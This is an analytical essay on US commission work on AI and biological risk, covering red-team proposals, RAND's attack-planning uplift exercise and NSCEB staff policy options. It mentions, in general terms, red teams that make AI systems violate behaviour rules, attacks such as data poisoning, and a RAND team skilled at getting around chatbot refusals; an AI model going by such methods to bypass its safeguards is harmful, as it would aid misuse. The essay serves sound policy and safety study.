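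They therefore asked for an entirely new type of reliability testing. They wanted the Defense Department to test continuously rather than once, make testing tools available throughout the department, update its test ranges, including simulated ones, for systems that use AI, and rebuild its processes for setting requirements for new systems. They wanted NIST to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools for judging AI models and data, working with government, industry and universities. They also suggested labels stating the narrow task for which a system was designed and tested. Anyone who moved the system to a different setting would have to test it again, though someone who wanted to use it to cause harm would ignore the label.

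The chapter also uses the word "misuse", but to describe an official relying on a tool beyond its limits or using it improperly. The commissioners wanted users and senior leaders to know those limits so that they would not misuse a system, and wanted the government to hold people accountable if they did. The chapter on civil liberties raises a related concern. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) summarized it, the argument was that public trust depends on assurance that the government's own use of AI will respect privacy and civil rights. Schmidt told Congress that the country needed a democratic model of AI to set against "digital authoritarianism".

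The commissioners also proposed a standing group of experts to advise agencies on responsible AI. They said it should combine AI with ethics, law, policy, economics, cognitive science and technology, including the techniques used to attack AI systems, but they did not list biology or medicine.

### Red teams and what they would attack

The proposal that sounds most like today's tests for biological misuse is in the threats chapter. In the January draft, NSCAI asked for dedicated offensive red teams "trying to break systems and make them violate rules for appropriate behavior". Testers do this when they try to talk a chatbot out of its refusals.

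The surrounding text presents the proposal as a response to the fourth threat, attacks on AI systems. An adversary might feed a system misleading inputs, corrupt the data it learns from, or copy the model. The commissioners cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1 percent of spending on AI research went to security. They defined "AI assurance" as the defensive science of protecting AI applications from attack.

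Because few people had the skills, the commissioners suggested that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, build communities of red-teamers who could serve many government projects. They pointed to a similar proposal from October 2020 by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and colleagues. It called for a national red team of military operators, intelligence analysts and AI researchers that would imitate realistic enemy attacks in a simulated operational environment. This was more ambitious than the commission's idea, but both proposals had red teams play an enemy attacking American AI, not a criminal using it.

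The draft's section on biotechnology begins on the same page as the red-team proposal, immediately below it. The commissioners proposed a method for making AI systems misbehave and warned about AI-designed pathogens, but they did not suggest using that method to investigate the risk from such pathogens.

The commission's main proposals on testing, with its biodefense proposal for comparison, were as follows.

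| Proposal | Who would act | Systems covered | What testers would look for | Biological misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reliability testing (TEVV), with continuous testing and updated ranges (final report) | Defense Department | AI that the department fields | Failure to perform as intended | No |
| Standards, metrics and tools (final report) | NIST | AI models and data in general | Grounds for confidence in a model | Not mentioned, but NIST could have added it |
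| Research on security and robustness, and stress testing (final report) | Federal research funders and national security agencies | AI used for national security | Brittleness, attacks, bias, hidden reasoning | No |
| Tests of people working with AI (final report) | National security research laboratories | AI that supports human decisions | Too much or too little trust, overload | No |
| Audits, and review of the most sensitive systems (final report) | Agencies critical to national security | Their own AI | Critical flaws and irresponsible use | No |
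| National AI Assurance Framework (January draft) | All government agencies | Key government AI systems | Ways an adversary could attack them | No |
| Dedicated red teams (January draft) | Defense Department and ODNI | Government AI projects | Ways to break a system or its rules | No |
| Privacy checks by red teams (January draft) | The government in general | Government AI, including commercial systems it buys | Leaks of personal data | No |
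| Update of the National Biodefense Strategy (January draft) | The government in general | None | No test | Yes, as a policy subject |

Most of these proposals cover commercial AI only once the government buys it. The privacy proposal is explicit about this, because it covers the government's own systems "including commercial systems it acquires".

NIST's task is the exception. The commissioners wanted NIST to lead the whole AI community in developing measurements, which companies could have applied to any model. In time, NIST could have developed a measure of biological misuse as part of that work. But the commissioners described the purpose of the measurements as giving confidence that a system would work. They also asked NIST to make tools for others to use, not to test companies' models itself.

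### What the proposals would have done about a chatbot

If agencies had carried out all of these proposals by November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Defense Department would have had a modern testing system. But nobody there would have had the job of testing ChatGPT, because it was not a department system. NIST would have had metrics that OpenAI could use to measure how often the chatbot gave wrong answers. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have had people skilled in making AI break its own rules, but those people would have been assigned to government projects.

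If an agency then bought the chatbot, a red team might well have got it to give a worrying answer about biology. The team would probably have reported this as a security flaw in the agency's copy. None of the proposals included measuring uplift, which would have shown whether the flaw mattered.

Even so, the delay would probably have been shorter than without the commission. Its plans would not have given a senior official a reason to ask how much a chatbot could help an attacker, but once one asked, the government would have had trained red-teamers and a standards agency that worked with AI companies.

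### Why the commissioners did not look at private models

Several members of the commission held senior jobs at companies that sell AI, and might have been reluctant to volunteer their companies' products for government tests. They included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who was about to take over at Amazon; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud. VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Moore abstained on chapters 2 and 11, on the military's digital foundations and on AI innovation, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

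There is little evidence for that suspicion. NSCAI was evidently willing to bring private companies into the defense against disinformation, and wanted the government to work more closely with them. Social media firms were already tracking foreign propaganda on their platforms, and the commissioners complained that the government coordinated with them only ad hoc. They called for a 24-hour operations center and for prize competitions to develop ways of detecting fake media.

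The kind of enemy the commissioners imagined explains more. For each threat in which an adversary uses AI against Americans, they proposed strengthening the defender. They recommended detection tools against AI-generated propaganda, AI-assisted cyber defense against AI-assisted hacking, better privacy law and stricter screening of foreign investment against data harvesting, and a broader defense strategy for biology. They asked for red teams only where the AI system itself was the target.

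Leaving out tests of commercial models makes sense if the adversary is China or Russia. A state with its own laboratories, genetic data and AI programs doesn't need an American company's model, and testing that model reveals little about what the state can do. Testing becomes useful when the feared attacker, such as a small group without a weapons program, depends on commercial models. The omission therefore followed from the commissioners' focus on rival states, as the rivalry argument predicts. The commission's defense mandate would also have allowed it to focus on terrorists, but it did not do so for biology.

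### What became law

The commission sent proposals to Congress before its final report. Besides the initial and interim reports, it issued two extra quarterly memorandums because it thought AI was changing too fast for a single set of recommendations at the end. The preface by NSCAI does not list the recommendations Congress had already adopted in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, or those the executive branch had taken up.

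Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act on January 1, 2021, when it overrode President Trump's veto. The commission's draft recommending an update to the National Biodefense Strategy came later that month, so the act could have reflected the recommendation only if the commissioners had made it earlier. The update did not need a law in any case, because the White House writes the strategy. President Biden issued a new one in October 2022, but any administration would probably have revised it after a pandemic that had killed about a million Americans, so the new strategy is weak evidence of the commission's influence.

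On testing, the fiscal 2021 act included a broad civilian AI program that directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems, which NIST published in January 2023. The commission's final report proposed something similar, but it came out two months after the act passed, so it cannot have been the source. The House Science Committee had put forward the program in its own bill, and it is better to say that Congress and the commission agreed on NIST's role than that one got the idea from the other. Their agreement also supports the continuity argument, because by early 2021 lawmakers with no particular interest in biological weapons had given NIST a general role in assessing AI.

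Congress came closest to legislating on AI and biology when it created the biotechnology commission, nine months after the final report. This meant another study of biotechnology, but Congress did not order anyone to test an AI model.

### The missing language models

In the threats chapter of its draft, NSCAI treated AI-written text as a propaganda tool. It warned that AI could produce original text and send a million people individually tailored messages. It did not consider that someone might ask such a system for help with laboratory work.

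A defense body that overlooked chatbots in March 2021 would not necessarily have ignored them two years later, when millions of people were using them. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, then its most capable language model, to selected developers in June 2020, but its answers were fluent but unreliable, and few people outside the field had used anything like it. Public studies of whether chatbots could help with a biological attack began to appear in 2023. The commissioners knew that AI was changing quickly, and compared any assessment of it at a single moment to trying "to catch lightning in a bottle".

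The commissioners' silence about testing biological design tools is harder to excuse. In November 2020, two months before the draft, DeepMind had shown that many of AlphaFold's predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory methods. The commissioners wrote that AI would help create engineered pathogens, but they did not publicly ask which tools could do so or how anyone would know. They may have discussed this in secret, since the preface exempts classified material from its claim of full transparency, though a classified finding would probably have left some trace in the unclassified recommendations.

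The AI commission's record shows that a defense framing was enough to produce a warning about AI and pathogens, but the warning did not lead the commissioners to propose a test. They had two years to follow it up and wrote hundreds of pages on other subjects, so their record comes close to being the most damaging evidence against the continuity argument. It falls short because the commission's treatment of biology was too brief to count as a study, and because the commission closed in October 2021, thirteen months before ChatGPT's release. The biotechnology commission is the better case for judging whether a defense body would have proposed a test once capable chatbots existed, because its staff began writing about AI in the year after that release.

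## What the biotechnology commission's staff wrote about AI models, 2023 to 2024

The biotechnology commission held its first official meeting in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots were already in wide use, so the commissioners had a reason to consider their biological risks, which the AI commission had lacked. In January 2024 the biotechnology commission's staff suggested that Congress could have NIST set up an independent group to assess the biological risks of AI models. This was the closest either commission had come to proposing a dangerous-capability evaluation. But the suggestion was one of eleven options, and that same month the staff told policymakers that chatbots did not yet significantly raise the risk of a biological weapon.

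### An interim report mostly about industry

NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023), published that December, divided the commission's work into preparing the government for biotechnology, speeding up innovation, and preventing misuse. By November 2023 the commissioners had consulted about 174 companies and industry associations, more than all the government offices, think tanks, national laboratories, universities and international bodies on their list combined. Of the three bills they had drafted, two were about agriculture and one would have coordinated biotechnology regulation across federal agencies. McKenzie (2024), in *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report*, a news item for the American Institute of Physics, described the recommendations as a way to advance the domestic biotechnology industry.

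The commissioners discussed AI mainly in the part about innovation, where they listed large language models among several kinds of data analytics that could speed up research. They wrote that other parts of the government had already explored the promise and risks of AI in depth, and that they were interested in helping experts adopt it. They planned to look at collaboration, the quality and quantity of biological data, and safeguards. They wrote only two things about safeguards: that people could misuse advanced computing systems, and that the commission needed to understand what protections could or should be adopted.

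The commissioners had also decided to leave most of biodefense to other advisory groups. In the part they kept, they planned to focus on whether new technologies, especially in combination, made it easier or harder to develop a biological weapon. An uplift test measures something very close to this for a chatbot. But the commission planned to study the question by consulting experts and working through scenarios in which existing policy proposals might fail, and it did not mention testing a model. The most concrete safeguard the commissioners discussed was DNA order screening, in which companies that make genetic material check what customers order. They noted that nobody had codified best practices for screening and said they would assess ways to do so.

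The commissioners complained in NSCEB's interim report that in much of the Defense Department any discussion of biotechnology was overwhelmingly about biological weapons, and they wanted officials to think more about fuels, materials and medicine. This gives some support to the continuity argument about what the defense establishment would have done alone, because it shows that Pentagon officials were preoccupied with biological weapons without any prompting from the AI safety community. But the commissioners thought that focus was too narrow. They were trying to persuade the military that biology was more than a source of danger, so they had little reason to urge it to look for new biological dangers.

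### Four short papers

NSCEB's staff published four papers on AI and biology in January 2024, each about two pages long. In the introductory paper, they named three risks. The first was that the United States might fail to use AI in biotechnology and lose ground to its competitors. The others were that inaccurate models could waste researchers' time and that AI could help someone create and spread a harmful biological agent. The staff wrote that there was very little quantitative research on this last risk.

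The paper on emerging technologies lists eleven useful applications, from drug discovery to a protein that keeps bread fresh for longer, and none of them concerns misuse. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reprinted all four papers in *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), a packet for a meeting that April on AI and automated laboratories, so the papers reached specialists as well as legislators. Three of the papers end with a note that staff wrote them with input from the commissioners and that the content does not necessarily represent the commission's official positions.

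### Who could do harm with which tool

The staff turned to misuse in NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), using their shorthand for the meeting of AI and biotechnology. They suggested that policymakers judge the risk by the type of tool and the user's laboratory skill and intentions, though they admitted that intentions are hard to determine. A table crossed two levels of skill with the two types of model.

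| User | Large language model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Advantages: gathers information and summarizes what is already known about pathogens. Risk: may make novices believe they know everything they need | Advantages: probably none, because an amateur could not use it. Risk: none of current concern |
| Expert | Advantages: gathers information, helps to fix failed experiments, suggests ideas. Risk: none of current concern | Advantages: fewer experiments needed to get results. Risks: more harmful pathogens, designs that escape screening, accidental harm from flawed data |

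NSCEB's staff were most concerned about experts using design tools. The other boxes in their table are less reassuring than they look, because the "advantages" could be advantages to anyone. For experts using chatbots, the staff listed help in thinking up new pathogens or toxins as an advantage, but wrote that there was no risk of current concern. Such help could be useful to an attacker as well as to a medical researcher designing a vaccine. If the staff had sorted the same entries by who was asking, the chatbot column would have contained more risks.

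The table also depended on the two kinds of model staying separate. The staff pointed out that one company had already announced a chatbot that operates a set of design tools, to make them easier to use for people without training in computer science. Only the company's employees had access, but a public version could give amateurs some of what the table lists only for experts.

### The judgment that chatbots added little

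Overall, the staff judged that large language models did not, "at this time", significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon. They reasoned that a chatbot might quickly find dangerous knowledge, but only because scientists had already published it, and that turning that knowledge into a weapon takes extensive hands-on training, which a chatbot cannot provide.

The argument about published knowledge is the weaker of the two, because a chatbot can provide a great deal of uplift by finding, explaining and combining public information. The argument about hands-on skill is stronger, but NSCEB's staff themselves listed help with failed experiments among the things a chatbot could offer an expert, and such advice replaces some of what a student learns from a supervisor.

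The staff cited a magazine article and a new RAND study. The study matters more because it is an experiment on the question the staff were answering.

### What RAND tested

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. The planners in its four invented scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Mouton, Lucas and Guest assigned the teams at random and did not disclose which chatbots they had used. Team members had seven weeks, and no more than 80 hours each, to write a plan, and did not have to carry out any laboratory work.

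Four biology experts and four security experts then marked each plan on a nine-point scale, from unworkable to flawless. The biologists scored whether the science was feasible and the security experts whether the operation was. All eight first scored separately, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest marks, and scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two marks into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalizes plans that are strong in one respect and hopeless in the other. A plan with 3.75 for biology and 2.75 for operations scored 3.21.

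Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, teams with LLM A 3.64, and teams with LLM B 2.96. The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 0.22 points lower than the four without. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored close to the range that the researchers called satisfactory.

### What a null result of that size can show

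With 12 teams, the study by Mouton and colleagues could detect only a large effect. They estimated that it could have detected a change of about one point in viability, which on their scale separates a plan that needs substantial revision from one that needs additional effort. They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take about 120 teams. Their published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the chatbot could have made plans worse or improved them by most of a point.

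Differences between teams were larger than any effect of the chatbots. The four internet-only teams had the same resources, yet their scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams in one scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and although they had a chatbot, their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting around a chatbot's refusals, scored highest. The researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to the chatbot. But fewer judges marked that plan, and they did so without the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

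The study also tested the chatbots with their refusals in place. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful answers in small pieces, and its users lost time checking them. This setup is right for studying an attacker who has to use a product as sold, but it is less informative about a model stripped of its safeguards, which the researchers did not test.

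Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023, but also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The second statement fits the evidence better. They also had reason to think the danger small because terrorists had used biological weapons in only 36 of the 209,706 attacks recorded over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. That record reflects how hard such attacks have been, but they could be easier for people with better tools.

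The null result also reached people who might have preferred a different one. Someone who recalled sharing earlier claims about the danger posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on an effective altruism forum, thinking it important to publicize a negative finding. The writer warned that the method was sensitive to who was on each team.

The commission's staff were less careful with RAND's result. RAND's researchers had found no statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to easily attribute to chance. The staff wrote that chatbots did not "significantly" increase the risk, which a legislator would naturally read as "by much". They also applied the result to creating a weapon, when RAND had tested only planning an attack. They had little time to consider the result, because RAND's newsletter item announcing the study, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of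 Biological Attacks?* (2024), is dated January 25, and the staff's paper came out the same month.

### How the judgment has aged

The staff's judgment dates from January 2024 and is based largely on models from summer 2023. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits the commission with a similar view as of late 2024, and may be referring to this paper. If so, the view was almost a year older than the survey suggests, and it was the staff's rather than the commission's.

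Later evidence has undermined the staff's view that the knowledge and advice AI models provide add nothing to what is on the internet. The same survey reported that AI had matched top teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments years before specialists expected. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons.

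The point about hands-on skill has held up better. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little lab experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that required relevant skills, some using chatbots and the internet, others only the internet. Results published in early 2026 showed that about 5 percent of the chatbot group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance. Like RAND's study, the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, and companies have since released stronger models.

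In 2024 NSCEB's staff thought the danger from chatbots was small. An official who believed them could still have had good reason to want tests, because the staff also wrote that few studies had measured the actual risk from particular models, and that future policies or industry practices could establish "safe and systematic ways" to assess it. They also urged developers to think about guardrails before chatbots became more sophisticated. Wanting a way to measure the danger was new for a body with a defense mandate. The AI commission had warned of AI-designed pathogens without asking how anyone would measure the risk.

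### Eleven options for policymakers

NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* sets out eleven staff options, seven of which would promote innovation. Its closing note, unlike those of the other papers, states that the options "represent ideas that the Commission is considering" on the way to official recommendations. They therefore had somewhat more standing than staff opinion and much less than a commission position.

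| Aim | Option | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Promote innovation | Collect and standardize biological data | A central office created by Congress or the President |
| Promote innovation | Dedicate a supercomputer to AI and biology | An agency such as the Energy Department |
| Promote innovation | Pilot a shared pool of computing, models and data for researchers | National Science Foundation |
| Promote innovation | Build a network of laboratories that outside researchers can use remotely | Research agencies, including the Energy Department |
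| Promote innovation | Form a consortium of government, industry and universities | An agency such as NIST |
| Promote innovation | Set up a working group with allies | Congress |
| Promote innovation | Create a sandbox for national security uses | Defense Department |
| Oversee models | Write guidance on publishing potentially harmful code and on guardrails | Defense, health, energy and science agencies, with developers and journals |
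| Oversee models | Establish an independent group to assess the risks of models | NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies |
| Assess future risk | Report every year on emerging threats and countermeasures | Intelligence agencies |
| Assess future risk | Compare American biotechnology with that of rivals | A new office in the executive branch |

The options for assessing future risk would not have involved testing models. The intelligence agencies would have reported on threats in general, in an unclassified document with a possible classified annex. NSCEB's staff hoped these reports would justify different kinds of oversight. As the rivalry argument would predict, the staff wanted the comparison with rivals to help the government calibrate its oversight so that the United States would not give up any competitive advantage.

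### The independent group under NIST

The independent group is the option closest to model testing. Congress would have authorized NIST, consulting the intelligence agencies, to set up and oversee a group of university and industry experts who understood both biotechnology and computing. The group would have assessed risks according to the type of model and the particular biological danger. The commission's staff stressed flexibility because models keep changing, and they wanted the group to work quickly and consistently so that it would not stifle innovation.

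The staff did not say whose models the group would examine, but private ones were almost certainly included. The worry about stifling innovation makes sense only if the group would assess models that companies and universities were developing, since a slow review of the Army's own software would not hold back an industry. The option appears under a heading about overseeing AI models for biotechnology, a category that the staff's papers use for both chatbots and design tools. The option therefore goes beyond reliability testing, unlike the AI commission's proposals on testing.

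NSCEB's staff wrote that Congress could authorize NIST to act, but authority to assess a model does not oblige a company to hand one over. If Congress had enacted the option word for word in 2024, a company could still have refused NIST's request for early access to its next chatbot. If the company had agreed and the group had found that the chatbot gave an amateur substantial help, the option would not have required a delay, a fix or even a published warning.

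The staff also did not say what an assessment would consist of. They did not mention uplift or red teaming here, and "risk assessment" can mean anything from a laboratory trial to a review of documents. Their demand for speed would have affected the choice of method. RAND's exercise took seven weeks of planning and a two-day meeting of judges, and it was still too small to find a modest effect. A group that had to assess many models quickly would probably have asked them difficult biology questions and had experts grade the answers. That is cheaper and faster, but it measures what a model knows and leaves uncertain how much the model would help a person.

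The commission's staff shared the defense framing and worried throughout about China, yet they still thought of having the government examine other people's models for biological risk. This counts against the rivalry argument's claim that people with a defense framing mean only reliability testing when they ask for tests. It is weaker evidence that the staff would have thought of the option on their own. They wrote three months after President Biden's executive order on AI, which they cited in the same paragraph, as a model for the shared pool of computing. Anyone who read that order would have seen that testing models for biological danger was already on the government's agenda.

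### The biosecurity organizations' reply

On April 9, 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biology program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University responded jointly to the commission. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) praised the commission's work and supported many of the options, including the independent group, but thought the commission's safeguards came too late in the process. Wastewater monitoring detects a pathogen that already exists, and DNA screening catches a design when someone tries to turn it into physical material. They wanted checks on the AI model before either point.

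Hopkins and colleagues therefore asked the commission to recommend mandatory evaluations and red teaming of highly capable models before release. At a minimum, these would test whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, either by bringing back a virus that no longer circulates or by making a new or more dangerous one. Developers would test their models first. A federal agency would then audit the results, test the most advanced models itself, and report to Congress on any further powers it needed. They argued that concentrating on these dangers would let the government leave the vast majority of work on AI and biology unobstructed.

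The reply was also more specific about the independent group. It recommended that, before creating the group, the commission make clear that the group would identify the most serious risks, define which models it covered, and set up ways to keep dangerous results from becoming public or reaching a laboratory. It also proposed tiers, with a rapid review for most tools and a rigorous one for those that might make it easier to create a pandemic pathogen. The tiers would have met the staff's concern about speed.

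Hopkins and colleagues disagreed more openly about competition. They wrote that a comparison with China was useful, but that the main aim of the government's oversight of AI and biology should be to protect the public from the gravest consequences, and that it should not be based mainly on what rivals were doing. They doubted that guidance on publishing code would work, because scientists have often shared the dangerous part with collaborators before they publish. They also asked for mandatory screening of DNA orders, limits on access to the riskiest design tools, identity checks for users of remote laboratories, and money to train more people to red-team models for biological threats, since there seemed to be too few.

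These organizations had come to AI from other work. The Johns Hopkins center had spent 25 years on epidemics, and atomic scientists founded the Federation after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their reply shows that by 2024 established biosecurity groups were calling for compulsory tests of AI models, as were people whose first concern was AI. These groups may not have reached the idea separately, because the Johns Hopkins center had brought together AI companies, federal officials and biosecurity experts in November 2023, and they had discussed red teaming and the need to share its results.

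The reply also identified a legal gap that the staff's option would not have closed. NIST was writing guidelines to help developers recognize dangerous capabilities, but Hopkins and colleagues could not tell whether any federal agency had the power to audit a company's model or to act if it found the model dangerous.

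## Where the commissions got their ideas about AI and biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published one of the studies that the biotechnology commission's staff cited in January 2024, and that April it was one of the four organizations that asked the commission for mandatory tests. Connections like this between the commissions and groups worried about catastrophe are easy to find. They don't by themselves prove influence, though critics of the AI safety community tend to treat each one as proof. The commissions could have shared people with that community without sharing its funding, and even shared funding would not mean they reached the same conclusions.

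### The commissioners

Eric Schmidt was the only person to sit on both commissions, and none of the 27 staff members NSCEB listed in December 2023 appears in NSCAI's *Staff List*, which names the AI commission's employees, interns and outside contributors. Apart from what Schmidt could tell them, the biotechnology commission's staff probably knew the AI commission's thinking mainly from its published work. Their interim report cited the AI commission's final report once, to support a remark that other government bodies had already explored AI in depth.

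Jason Matheny, who later ran RAND, was one of the AI commission's 15 members and had worked in both catastrophic-risk research and American intelligence. He had worked on biosecurity and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2007 he published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research that American intelligence agencies might use. While serving on the commission, he also led Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy had paid to launch.

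Matheny's membership makes the AI commission weaker evidence of what a defense body would have thought without the AI safety community. If he suggested the warning about AI and engineered pathogens, that community deserves some of the credit, and so do the intelligence agencies. The commissioners did not sign individual chapters, so the published report does not show who wrote the passage. Matheny's presence also limits how much influence anyone can claim for the community, because he had two years to argue for testing commercial models for biological misuse and the commission still did not recommend it.

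Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, took questions about AI risk seriously before Open Philanthropy existed. As president of the main American association of AI researchers, he organized a panel in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of AI, including whether people might lose control of it. In 2025 he and colleagues published research on how AI protein-design tools could defeat the screening of DNA orders, but that was four years after the AI commission closed and is not evidence that he raised the subject there.

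Schmidt brought his own network. In 2017 he co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization. In October 2021, the month the AI commission closed, he started the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that recommends ways for the United States to stay competitive in AI and other technologies. He hired the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, to run it. Angela Ponmakha, the commission's director of operations, became its chief of staff, according to the project's *Who We Are*.

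The biotechnology commission drew on this network too. NSCEB's interim report cited a 2022 Schmidt Futures strategy for the American bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biology. That strategy is about industrial growth, so Schmidt's documented influence on the commission was mostly in the area that already interested it most.

### The staff

The biotechnology commission's leaders came mainly from Congress and the national security agencies. Paul Arcangeli had been staff director of the House Armed Services Committee (ExecutiveGov, 2023). Dawn Meyerriecks had run science and technology at the CIA, and Dov Zakheim had been the Pentagon's chief financial officer. Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, is an executive at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies. She was director of technology and national security at the National Security Council in 2021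 and 2022 (NSCEB, *Dr. Michelle Rozo*). Matheny led White House work on technology and national security at the time, so the two almost certainly worked together.

Caitlin Frazer, the executive director, had been legislative director to Senator Jon Ossoff and had worked at the State Department, according to her biography for a CNAS conference. Sam Weiss Evans, who led the work on biosecurity, came from Harvard's program on science, technology and society. The Hertz Foundation's *Sam Weiss Evans, DPhil* says he had spent twenty years studying how institutions could govern new technologies such as bioengineering. Neither began their career in the AI safety community.

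Other staff members had links to organizations that Open Philanthropy funded. Anna Puglisi had been a senior fellow at one of them, CSET, where she worked on biotechnology. Before that she was the government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, and her published work is largely about how China acquires foreign technology. Her time at CSET links her to an AI safety funder, but she brought the commission a counterintelligence officer's knowledge of China.

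The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the fellowship program that Open Philanthropy helped to start, says that some of its former fellows have taken full-time jobs at the commission. The claim appears in a recruitment notice, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which does not name the fellows or give dates. The first fellows started work only after 2022, so any who joined the commission must have done so after Congress had set its mandate, though some could have arrived in time to work on the AI papers of January 2024. Separately, one fellow worked on commission business in Senator Young's office.

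Private money therefore supported at least one person who worked on the commission's business. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an unofficial compilation, puts Good Ventures' support for Horizon in 2023 at $11.8 million. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the host organization entirely directs each fellow's work. A senator can direct a borrowed biosecurity specialist's work but has less control over which studies the specialist already knows. This is one way a funder could have had an effect without giving any instruction.

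The AI commission, NSCAI, also drew on outsiders, and thanked about 60 contributors by name without giving their employers. They included Jeffrey Ding, who had studied China's AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, and John Bansemer and Andrew Imbrie, both of CSET. Their published specialties were AI, cybersecurity and foreign policy. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari wrote that the commission had met hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and had received classified briefings. He also thanked federal agencies for lending it civilian and military staff. With so many contacts, the commission would have heard from the AI safety community, but it would have heard much more from the Pentagon.

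### What the third staff paper cited

The staff of the biotechnology commission (NSCEB) gave their fullest account of misuse in the third of their four papers on AI and biology, and its footnotes are the best evidence of what they were reading. Of the ten notes, one cites the staff's own first paper and two cite the same CSET explainer on AI and biological risk, so the notes cite eight outside works in all.

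Besides the explainer, these are RAND's experiment with teams planning an attack, a report by Sarah Carter and colleagues for NTI, material from Helena (an organization that brings experts together on global problems), an article in *Foreign Policy*, and a press release from the drug company Recursion. The other two are statements to forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in the autumn of 2023, one by Alexander Titus, a member of the commission, and the other by Sean McClain, who runs the drug-design company Absci.

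| Work | Date | Who funds the author or publisher | What the staff used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's explainer | December 2023 | Open Philanthropy, with $97 million by 2021 | The table of tools and users, and the danger from experts with design tools |
| RAND's experiment | January 2024 | Mainly government, with Open Philanthropy grants from 2023 | The judgment that chatbots added little |
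| NTI's report | 2023 | Private donors, including Open Philanthropy | The point that dangerous findings were already in print |
| Helena's material | 2023 | Private sources | The lack of studies measuring actual risk |
| *Foreign Policy* article | November 2023 | A commercial publisher | The judgment that chatbots added little |
| Titus's statement | 2023 | Written by a member of the commission | The need for systematic ways to assess risk |
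| Recursion's press release | January 2024 | The company | A chatbot that operates design tools |
| McClain's statement | 2023 | His company | The need for flexible policy |

No federal agency wrote any of the eight sources, even though the commission could demand information from every department. A public paper could not cite classified material, so the notes may understate what the staff had learned from the government. But unclassified federal work on how much AI models could help an attacker was also scarce at the time, and the staff had to use what existed.

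Three of the four research organizations in the table had taken money from Open Philanthropy. A grant to an institution does not show who paid for a particular study, and RAND has many sponsors. A funder's identity is also a poor guide to a study's conclusions. RAND's finding that chatbots made no measurable difference supported the staff's most reassuring sentence, which is not what one would expect if Open Philanthropy had been paying for alarming results.

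CSET's influence is clearer, because the staff acknowledged adopting their table from its explainer. Sorting the risks by user and by tool led the staff to ask what an AI model adds to a particular person's abilities.

The interim report, a month earlier, suggests the same route. In its first printed mention of the subject, NSCEB wrote that it was exploring whether advances in data analysis for biology raised national security concerns, and cited two documents from 2023, the NTI report and President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy partly funded both NTI and RAND, and RAND had advised the White House on the order. The commission might have reached the question without either of them, but its notes show no other source.

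### The meetings

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable in Washington with funding from the Future of Life Institute. More than 50 people attended, including officials of the biotechnology commission and staff from the offices of Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan. The Federation later proposed that the government create a rapid program to measure uplift, but said that participants did not necessarily endorse the options it listed.

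The event came too late to influence the commission's main report. If anything, it shows ideas passing from the commission to the event. The Federation cited the commission staff's third paper when it explained what design tools might add to an expert's abilities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote a background paper for the participants, twice cited the commission's 2025 report. He also reported the RAND result accurately, along with an OpenAI test that had found at most a "mild uplift". By then people in the AI safety community were reading the commission's work and repeating evidence that did not suit their case.

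People can easily attend the same meeting without sharing views. Frazer had set up Houlahan's congressional office years earlier, but that does not show that the two held the same position on AI.

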